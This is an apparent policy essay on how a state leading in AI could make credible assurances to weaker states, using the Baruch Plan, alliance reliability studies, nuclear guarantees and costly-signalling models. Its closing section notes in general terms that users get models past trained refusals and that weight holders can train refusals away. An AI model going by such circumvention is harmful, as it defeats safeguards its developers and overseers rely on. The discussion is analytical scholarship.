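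The American negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, made the plan tougher before he presented it on 14 June. The earlier report had contained nothing about punishment because, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report's drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted swift penalties for anyone who broke the agreement, and he wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator.

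In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the United States give up its bombs only near the end of the transition to international control. One of the international authority's earliest tasks would be to find out where all the world's uranium and thorium were. Control would then come into force in stages, and the United States would hand over information and facilities as each stage required. It would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once the whole system was in "effective operation" and punishments for violations were in place. Baruch gave no date for this and did not say who would decide that the system was effective.

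The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States could still have walked away having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

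Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Arrangements for checking compliance would follow, violators would face punishment under their own country's laws, and the veto would stay. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first, and Washington could not accept a plan that required it to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

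The Soviet objections went beyond the timetable. Inspectors who located mines and laboratories would also have located targets for American bombers. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation, expected any control body to be American in practice. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. A better sequence of stages would not have met this objection to domination.

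Baruch and the Soviet delegates argued at length about the veto, though it mattered less than the stages. As Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out, a serious violation by a great power would have broken up the arrangement. The others would then have had to decide whether to go to war, regardless of the voting rules. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

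At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that contained Bernard Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, which were among the ten, had no bomb projects to give up and could only gain from a limit on the great powers. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

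Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter the Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They also describe a problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have found in arms control generally, which is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other.

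Many American officials also saw little need for concessions, because they expected to keep their atomic monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended that November, according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972). Stalin could risk refusing partly because the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of its targets were. An AI leader's rival might be in a much worse position to refuse.

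Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing conclusions from the outcome of a single case, because one large shock could have changed it. The Baruch Plan is more useful as a record of what a rival is likely to object to. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that narrower enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the agency the plan proposed, followed in 1957, when Britain also had the bomb.

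### What an AI leader would need from other states

The United States had practical reasons to treat its allies well after 1945. It needed their soldiers to help defend Europe and bases within reach of the Soviet Union. It also wanted customers for its factories and wanted to keep Western Europe's industry and skilled workers out of Soviet control. Marshall aid served these American interests as well as European ones, and the same interests gave even bankrupt allies some bargaining power.

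AI and robots that reduced an AI leader's need for trade could also do much of its fighting, so it would need fewer foreign soldiers. If it no longer had a rival, it would also stop needing allies against one. The leader would depend on others for longer if, as Mazarr expects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, very advanced AI arrives in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

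In Ikenberry's account, a leading state also accepts limits out of self-interest, because it expects to decline and wants the rules to protect it when it does. An AI leader that expects its lead to keep growing might lack this reason. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating, but they see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. An AI leader might therefore never have so much power that giving some up seemed a small loss.

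A leader that needed nothing from others would also have less reason to rule them. Athens stopped Naxos from leaving the Delian League because it wanted the island's ships and money. An AI leader might not care whether Kenya left, and Kenya could then lose its protection and its access to frontier AI without the leader ever threatening it.

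## How reliable have security guarantees been?

A leader that did not care whether Kenya stayed in the settlement might not care whether anyone attacked Kenya either. Allies of great powers have long had this worry. Researchers who counted how often states kept their promises to one another in war found rates from one in seven to three in four, depending on the period and on what counts as keeping a promise.

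### Why a nuclear guarantee is hard to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state hardly needs to say it will defend its own territory but has to work to convince anyone that it will defend someone else's. Nuclear weapons make this harder. If the Soviet army had overrun France in the 1960s, an American nuclear response would have exposed American cities to Soviet missiles, and a president might have decided that France was not worth the risk. Charles de Gaulle raised this with John F. Kennedy in 1961, asking in effect whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

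A threat can deter even if it probably won't be carried out. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, quotes Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, who thought that 5 percent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Suppose an attacker would gain G if nobody retaliated and lose L if the guarantor did, and let p be the chance of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − p)G > pL, so the guarantee deters whenever p is above G/(G + L). If L is 19 times G, any p above 5 percent is enough. But the ally also has to consider that an attacker might miscalculate, and at 5 percent credibility there would then be a 95 percent chance that the guarantor did not retaliate.

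To convince its allies that it would defend them, Washington made it hard for the United States to stay out of a war. It stationed thousands of troops on their territory. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) calls this "skin in the game". NATO also set up nuclear sharing, under which some allied air forces trained to deliver American bombs that stayed in American custody. Schelling thought the small Western garrison in Berlin worked the same way as the troops elsewhere. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it almost impossible for Washington to do nothing.

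### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes how states fear both abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a war over interests they do not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. If Japan ties its forces closely to America's, Washington will find it harder to desert Japan, but Japan will also find it harder to stay out of an American war.

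The guarantor has a similar problem. Lanoszka (2018) explains in *Atomic Assurance* that a strong promise may encourage the ally to press its own disputes harder, while a weak one may tempt the enemy to attack. Sukin argues that protected states also have reason to fear their guarantor's recklessness, though researchers have usually treated entrapment, or being drawn into an ally's war, as the guarantor's worry. A war over the ally's security would probably take place on or near the ally's territory, so the guarantor may be more willing to escalate. Britain refused to join an American intervention in Indochina in 1954 largely because it feared that China would respond and start a global war. Some British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to gain more influence over American decisions.

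In 2021, Sukin tested whether security guarantees replace national forces, using an online experiment on 1,233 people in Britain. They read about a Russian attack on a NATO country, and she varied how credible the American guarantee was. If guarantees replaced national forces, a more credible one should have reduced support for British military spending, but she found little evidence that it did. A credible guarantee made people more afraid of a war driven by the United States and more willing to invest in British nuclear forces. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so the result may not apply to countries without them. Voters in a survey may also think differently from ministers in a crisis.

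Because allies also fear entrapment, a guarantor that breaks one promise may not lose everyone's trust. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that allies may welcome the United States abandoning one of them if they fear escalation more than the consequences of that disloyalty. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities*, allies also often oppose their protector's distant wars because they expect those wars to exhaust it. Poland might therefore be relieved if an AI leader refused to fight over Taiwan, though Japan would probably be alarmed.

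### How often did allies keep their promises in war?

The earliest counts, in two studies from the 1980s, found that states honoured their alliances in only 27 and 23 percent of cases (Storm 2023, *Measuring alliance reliability*). Those studies mainly checked whether a state had joined its ally's war. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) objected that many treaties promise something else. A neutrality pact requires a state to stay out, and a defence pact may cover only attacks by a particular enemy or in a particular region. The paper compared what each state did with what its treaty required, and found that states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

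Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this method to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018). The fulfilment rate fell to 50 percent for all alliances and 41 percent for those that promised defence. Storm counts 59 tests of defence alliances in their data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onwards. Allies kept 14 percent of the later promises, which implies they had kept about 61 percent of the earlier ones. Defence allies therefore seem to have become much less reliable just as the United States was building its network of alliances.

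That conclusion would be too harsh, because some of the later cases are odd. Every treaty that a war activates counts as a separate case, so the Suez war of 1956 produced four broken promises to Egypt alone. The Arab League accounts for seven failures in all. All five United States cases count as broken, and two of them come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised through two treaties to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other.

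Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also count the 1958 crisis over Taiwan as a broken American promise, because under their rule a state has fought only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. In August China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. The United States supplied artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted supply convoys, and landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. China declared a ceasefire in October, and Taiwan kept the islands. The treaty was much vaguer than Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rule. It committed each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", so Taiwan's government could reasonably have thought that the guarantee had worked.

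*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) compares several datasets and coding rules and estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances activated by war over two hundred years. Reliability still fell after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a small number of closely related cases accounted for much of the decline. Two-thirds seems the best single figure for the whole period, but it averages states as different as Arab League members and nineteenth-century monarchies, so it gives Estonia little help in judging how reliable the United States would be.

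A larger problem is that attackers choose which guarantees to test. Suppose 80 firm guarantees each have a 95 percent chance of being kept, and 20 doubtful ones each have a 25 percent chance. If all 100 were tested, the guarantors would keep about 81. But if attackers tested only two of the firm guarantees and ten of the doubtful ones, the guarantors would keep four or five of the twelve, and the recorded rate would be about 37 percent. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, and NATO was not among them. Its members invoked the alliance's defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that case is not in the data because the attacker was not a state.

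Selection can also make an ally look more reliable than it is. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies seem more reliable mainly because they tend to live in peaceful regions, where nobody tests their promises. Some doubtful guarantees may have lasted for decades because no one wanted to attack. NATO's survival is consistent both with a firm American commitment and with a Soviet Union that never intended to invade, so a weaker state cannot infer from it how far to trust an American AI leader.

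The reasons promises failed are more useful than the average rate of failure. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that, in the data up to 1944, states were more likely to break a promise if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their promises more often, which Leeds attributed to their having less to lose by it. Rapid progress in AI would change the leader's power after the signing, and perhaps its way of making policy if officials began to rely on AI for advice.

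### Do guarantees prevent attacks?

A guarantee that deters everyone never has to be honoured, so one test of guarantees is whether protected states are attacked less often. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study of disputes from 1816 to 2000. The study found that states whose alliances required a lot of peacetime military coordination were 23 percent less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than states whose alliances required little.

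Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, asked whether nuclear states deter attacks on their friends by announcing a commitment or by stationing nuclear weapons in those countries. An announcement binds the guarantor because backing down would damage its reputation. A deployment is a sunk cost, which the guarantor pays whether or not a war comes. They identified 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000 and reported that hosting the weapons had no effect on a state's chance of being attacked. But a defence pact with a nuclear state was one of the best ways to avoid attack, and much more effective than an ordinary alliance.

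The finding about deployments is less certain than the finding about pacts. A nuclear state may send weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are. Deterrence may also never have been their main purpose. Sorg finds that a wish to assure allies and keep a sphere of influence explains the location of US nuclear deployments better than extended deterrence does.

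Stationing troops in an ally's territory may make a guarantee more credible. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) argues that lasting deployments there signal commitment, whereas forces stationed nearby leave others unsure what the guarantor will do. Lanoszka finds that allies see it the same way, and that they care more about conventional troops than about nuclear weapons on their soil. Troops can fight, and a government that wants to remove them has to do so openly. Estonia might therefore still want soldiers even if an AI leader signed a public treaty to protect it from Russia.

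### Why protected allies still wanted the bomb

Allies that trusted their guarantees should have had little reason to build nuclear weapons, but the statistical evidence is mixed. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2013) found that guarantees significantly reduced the tendency of protected states to seek the bomb. Yet 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016). Both findings can be true, since allies may have tried less often than they would have without protection. Guarantees also tend to go to states in danger, which have more reason to want a bomb.

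France went furthest. It had begun work on a bomb before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. The Suez crisis had strengthened the case for one, because the United States had pressed France and Britain to give up an operation they considered vital. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated command in 1966, but it stayed in the alliance, so it had both the American guarantee and a weapon it could use if the guarantee failed. Badalassi and Gloriant call France's independence "partially illusory", since its security still depended heavily on NATO, but the United States could not take its bomb away. Britain's force was less independent because it came to rely on American technology.

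West Germany had perhaps the strongest guarantee of any ally, with hundreds of thousands of American troops and access to American nuclear weapons under NATO arrangements, but its leaders were still interested in having their own bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied the years from 1954 to 1969 and argued that reassurance alone had not stopped them, and that the United States also had to threaten to withdraw its protection if they went ahead and promise to continue it if they didn't. The threat worked because West Germany depended so heavily on American forces.

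Miller finds this convincing but asks what the promise had to include. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped the idea, West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again, even though American troops were still stationed there. The West Germans seem to have wanted some share in nuclear decisions as well as protection. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

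Lanoszka doubts that threats of abandonment work as well as Gerzhoy suggests, because fear of abandonment is what makes allies want a bomb. He thinks that economic and technological pressure is more effective, and that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it. South Korea's experience supports part of his argument. According to Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, its interest in nuclear weapons grew after President Richard Nixon withdrew an American infantry division. In 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to remove the remaining ground troops, a nuclear scientist in Seoul suggested that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory, but these had not made up for the prospect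 of losing the troops.

Under the settlement, a weaker state's own AI programme would serve the same purpose as France's nuclear weapons. The leader could threaten to end its protection or frontier access unless the state closed the programme, but the threat would also show how dependent the state was about to become. West Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons but kept the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess nuclear fuel. A government that agreed not to train large models might similarly insist on keeping its engineers and data centres, so that it could start again if the leader broke its commitments.

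### Pledges weaker than a treaty

Diplomats often use the word "assurance" for any security promise weaker than a guarantee. Those attached to the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover both attacks by others and the nuclear states' own conduct. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain told the UN Security Council that they would seek its immediate action if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. Each had a veto, so any of the three could have blocked action against itself or a friendly state. India, which had wanted firmer protection, stayed out of the treaty.

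The five recognised nuclear states renewed these pledges in 1995 and said they would not use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members, with exceptions that varied by state. No state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so the assurances have held. The pledges probably contributed little to this, because the nuclear states had many other reasons not to use the weapons.

Ukraine received a similar promise in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and borders and not to use force against it or economic pressure to control it. They also promised to go to the Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression involving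 nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but the United States deliberately avoided any obligation to fight.

Russia broke its assurance to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full invasion in 2022. The memorandum contained no penalty for this, and Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions on both occasions. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine, so they arguably kept their word, and they later supplied it with large amounts of weapons.

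The Budapest Memorandum resembles an AI settlement more closely than NATO does, because Ukraine gave up a source of power in return for promises from a stronger neighbour. It is uncertain how much safety the nuclear warheads would have provided, since Ukraine would have needed to take operational control of them and pay for their upkeep, probably under heavy pressure from both Moscow and Washington. But Ukraine gave up that option permanently and had to rely on promises that Russia could break at any time.

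The later offers to Ukraine have been more detailed. In 2024 the United States and several European countries signed ten-year agreements to supply weapons and training, but did not promise to fight. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in December 2025 that Washington had offered 15 years of security guarantees and that he wanted up to 50. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops after a ceasefire. Moscow had repeatedly rejected Western troops in Ukraine, so a plan to send them only after a ceasefire gave it another reason to keep fighting. The length of a guarantee would also matter in an AI settlement, because 15 years may be too short for a state that has permanently given up its means of resistance.

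### Allied doubts in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's experience and President Trump's treatment of allies have made older guarantees look less secure. His administration's 2025 security strategy and 2026 defence strategy, which the Asan Institute examined, also make protection sound more conditional because they judge allies by whether they carry their "fair share" of the burden. The administration has called South Korea, Poland, Germany and the Baltic states, among others, "model allies". A country on that list may feel safer for now but will know that Washington can remove it.

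In early March 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron offered Europe an additional guarantee, which he called "forward deterrence". France would increase its arsenal for the first time since the 1990s, from an estimated 290 warheads, and might temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries. According to AP's *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026), talks had begun with Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Partners could take part in exercises and support French forces with radar, air defences and long-range conventional weapons. The French president alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

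European governments responded quickly. The Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* reports that Germany announced a nuclear steering group with France and promised conventional support for a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. By late October the initiative had ten partners. EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026) describes an exercise that month in which British Typhoons flew with French Rafales on a simulated nuclear mission. Britain and France had already declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent.

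De Gaulle asked whether the United States would risk New York to defend Paris, and a Polish government can ask whether France would risk Paris to defend Warsaw. France has more reason than the United States to fight for its neighbours, because it is closer to the danger and its economy is tied to theirs. But it has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia, which has 1,718 deployed warheads according to the Atlantic Council. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the French policy can succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue. The policy therefore adds to the American guarantee more than it replaces it.

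French politics is another weakness. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz 2026) describes a race to build the arrangements faster than French politics can undo them, and France elects a new president in 2027. Even a president who kept the policy could strain the alliance. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes 2026) warns that poor coordination between Paris and NATO could send Russia confusing signals and make allies more anxious about the American umbrella.

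South Koreans have discussed building their own nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility in 2023. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026) treats this as a turning point because earlier calls had come from lower-ranking conservatives. In the Washington Declaration that April, South Korea gained a larger role in nuclear consultations with the United States and reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This calmed the debate, but in a 2025 poll about three-quarters of South Koreans still favoured a national bomb. Among the country's experts and officials, however, a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies found 53 percent opposed and 34 percent in favour. People whose work involves sanctions and the American alliance seem to find the bomb less attractive.

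These doubts have not yet broken the alliances. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* argues that America's core allies are not hedging as many people predicted, despite Trump's talk of annexing Greenland. They have few good alternatives, so their loyalty is weak evidence that they trust the United States. The European talks with France are better evidence of what allies think, because governments sure of American protection would have less reason to seek French protection as well.

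### Who protects a state from its protector?

Most of these guarantees promise protection from outsiders. NATO was supposed to protect West Germany from the Soviet Union, and the studies of deterrence measure whether outsiders attacked. An AI settlement would also have to protect its members from the leader, and a good record against outsiders is little help in judging whether it would.

The Soviet Union had promised to defend Hungary, both in a treaty between the two countries and through the Warsaw Pact. In 1956 a new Hungarian government announced that it would leave the pact, and the Soviet army crushed it. Storm's table lists the Soviet promise as violated, just as it lists the promises of Arab states that failed to fight for Egypt. The two kinds of violation are very different, since Hungary was invaded by its ally and Egypt was only left without help.

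The things that make a guarantee believable can also make the protected state easier to dominate. Soviet troops were already in Hungary when the 1956 crisis began. An AI leader that ran Estonia's air defences and protected its computer networks would be strongly committed to defending the country, but could also switch those systems off during a dispute with the government.

AI might even solve de Gaulle's problem while making it harder to protect a weaker state from its own guarantor. A leader whose missile defences could stop nearly every warhead would risk little by defending Estonia, but those defences would also shield it from retaliation by anyone who tried to help Estonia against it. Europeans who doubt Washington in 2026 can still turn to Paris, but a French guarantee would offer very little protection against a leader that French missiles could not reach.

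## Which assurances could an AI leader make believable?

If no third country can protect a weaker state from the leader, that state has to rely on limits the leader places on itself. Other governments would have to believe these limits will hold even when the leader could safely break them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use AI to destroy them, so that they would have no reason to attack first.

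A settlement needs more than that. Washington has a selfish reason to reassure China because China might attack American data centres, which Kenya could not do. Patell and Guest deal only with threats to a country's survival, while a government that has signed a settlement may worry more about losing access to its AI models or having its elections manipulated. The obstacles they describe arise from changes in the leader, so they apply to every weaker state. Their remedies are less widely useful, because a device that punishes a military attack does nothing for Kenya if the leader switches off the models that Kenyan hospitals use.

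### Why a sincere promise may not hold

One obstacle is that the leader's gains from breaking its word may come to far exceed any penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $500 billion if it attacked another country. That is a large sum today, but it might be trivial if AI had made the US economy several times larger. The leader's past good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence that it will keep its word.

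The leader's intentions may also change, under a new president or even the same one. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Foreign governments may expect the leader to become aggressive by default, because no official has ever held so much power and nobody's record shows how they would use it.

A large enough penalty would also restrain an aggressive successor, but only if the successor could not cancel it. Many of the proposed devices therefore put something outside the leader's control.

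### Four ways to make a promise costly

An aggressive leader can give the same speech as a restrained one, so other governments learn little from words alone. Researchers have instead studied costly signals, actions that a bluffing state should be less willing to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs. The four mechanisms differ in when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions.

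A state ties its hands when it takes on a cost that it will bear only if it breaks its word, as a president does by making a public promise that voters might punish him for breaking. A sunk cost, such as $50 billion spent on vaccines for poor countries to show goodwill, is gone whether or not the leader later attacks anyone. An installment cost, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, also falls due whatever the state does, but in the future. A state pays a reducible cost now and can recover it later by acting as it said it would. Quek's example is building bomb shelters, which costs money immediately but makes a later war less damaging. Patell and Guest reverse this for assurances, so the leader hands over something valuable and gets it back by keeping the peace.

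Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about a country that had threatened war over a piece of territory at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat on a scale from 0 to 6. When the cost was reducible, the average rating was 3.11 at a cost of 0, 4.04 at 2 and 4.95 at 10. With the other three kinds, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than none. The experiment is only weak evidence about assurances, because the respondents were judging threats and were not officials, but it suggests that a leader may gain nothing from a low-cost gesture.

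Threats and assurances also differ in the danger they create. Fearon found that leaders making threats do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war because they then face a penalty for backing down. When a leader ties his hands against starting a war, the same kind of penalty helps to keep the peace.

### How large must the penalty be?

Patell and Guest set out the problem as a game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the other state does not know which. The leader can accept a penalty m for breaking its promise. The other state then either fights a preventive war or holds off, and if it holds off, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains V from domination, compared with what it would have had in peace. It therefore leaves the other state alone only if

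m ≥ V.

With a penalty that large, the other state does not need to know whether the leader is aggressive. Accepting the penalty usually does not reveal this, because an aggressive leader would also rather accept it than face an attack. But an aggressive leader might refuse a very large penalty if it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up. Its refusal would then show that it is aggressive.

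Sunk costs do not make a leader's assurances more believable. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leader 20 worse off, and V, its gain from later domination, is 50. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because it would both avoid the war and gain V. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one, and a leader that willingly sank 50 ought to look suspicious. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

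The size of V is hard to guess. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay in favour of defensive weapons, assigns illustrative payoffs of 95 to each great power if they agree on mutual security and 100 to the winner if one dominates. V is then only 5, because AI would make both countries rich anyway, so a modest penalty would be enough. But the essay concedes that these figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred territory. V also depends on the victim. Beijing would probably value control of Taiwan far more than control of Chile, so a penalty that protected Chile might not protect Taiwan.

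To show how changing intentions affect the result, Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive. If c is the other state's cost of fighting now and L is its loss if the leader subjugates it, holding off costs it pL on average. It therefore holds off only if

p ≤ c/L.

This assumes that the penalty no longer restrains the changed leader, perhaps because the new government values domination more or has found a way around it. If m were still at least as large as V, the leader would stay restrained however aggressive it had become.

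Suppose L is 100. A strong rival with a c of 20 holds off as long as p is no more than 20 percent. A weak state for which war would be almost as bad as subjugation, with a c of 95, holds off unless p is above 95 percent. Such a state may therefore acquiesce even when it fully expects the leader to dominate it, so the leader would be wrong to take its silence as a sign of trust.

An assurance that is good enough to prevent an attack may be much too weak to win a signature, because a state can refuse to sign without having to fight. Suppose signing is worth 10 points more to Kenya than refusing if the leader keeps its word, and 30 points less if it doesn't, because Kenya has given up its fallback. Kenya should then sign only if the chance of betrayal is below 25 percent. At 30 percent it would refuse, even though it might be far too weak to fight the leader if the chance were 90 percent.

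Even a modest assurance might dissuade a rival that could attack from doing so. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one. If China is also 90 percent sure that Washington would then use the advantage to subjugate it, the overall risk of subjugation is 22.5 percent, above the 20 percent limit for a state with a c of 20. An assurance that lowered China's 90 percent estimate to 70 percent would cut the overall risk to 17.5 percent, and China would hold off, even though it would still think Washington would probably abuse its power.

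### Pledges and laws

The simplest assurance is a public pledge to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, but the United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter, so another general promise would add little. Voters at home and governments abroad could punish the leader for breaking the pledge. But American voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign rival, especially if their country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, which would do little harm to a leader that no longer needed their cooperation.

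Patell and Guest reply that the leader's reputation would probably still suffer somewhat, since even a dominant state may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. They also think regular diplomacy helps with changing intentions, because each new government has to repeat the pledge or visibly stop repeating it. Appointing officials with a long record of restraint gives foreigners some further evidence. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways a treaty may work, by creating a commitment or by serving as a costly signal. A treaty that is only a signal shows what the leader wanted when it signed.

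Domestic law is harder to abandon than a speech. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before any first strike, which they define as a nuclear or non-nuclear attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees, but an attack with advanced AI might be over within hours, before the report was due. Presidents have also read the law narrowly, as when the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities".

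A new law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons could fall outside it because the attack was short and no service members did the fighting. Secrecy rules leave another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can report a covert action to only eight senior members of Congress, and the defence secretary can restrict what Congress learns about the most sensitive weapons programmes. Patell and Guest would narrow both exceptions, though they warn that a law about secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

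Congress can repeal a law, and its majority may support an aggressive president. But repeal takes time and happens in public, so other governments would get some warning. Laws about war would not have helped the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, because an export control order cut them off. Weaker states would need a similar law on access, perhaps one requiring notice and a court hearing before any cut-off. China could offer much weaker legal assurances, because its legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party.

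### Rules written into AI models

A leader could also train its AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty. Developers describe how they want a model to behave in a model specification, then train the model to follow it. A government could require every powerful model to refuse to help plan a coup abroad or design weapons for a surprise attack. Even a rule that officials could easily remove would give other governments some evidence of the leader's present intentions.

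A rule that officials could not remove would be much more reassuring. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it very difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy its adversaries later. An AI leader could guarantee that its models lack dangerous abilities, or that they will not use those abilities even when ordered to. Neither guarantee is available today. A model that is generally good at science will probably also be good at designing weapons, so its developers would have to suppress abilities that would otherwise emerge. Users regularly get models to do things that their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

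Foreign governments would have to check that the models they know about follow the rule and that the leader is not hiding other powerful models. To check the known models, inspectors need access that might also teach them how to build one. The leader might pass every test on those models while keeping a different one in a military data centre, so inspectors would probably also have to track large numbers of chips across its territory.

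The rule would also have to cover what the models invent. An AI that refused every military request could still help develop a better sensor or a cheaper rocket engine, which the leader could turn into weapons without further help from AI. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block much useful research.

Assurances about successor systems are the hardest to make believable. AI already helps to build new AI, so a model that respects sovereignty might help to build one that does not. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor carried the same rule. No one knows how to make a rule persist reliably across many generations of models. A way to do so would also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, and whoever wrote the rule could lock in a bad one.

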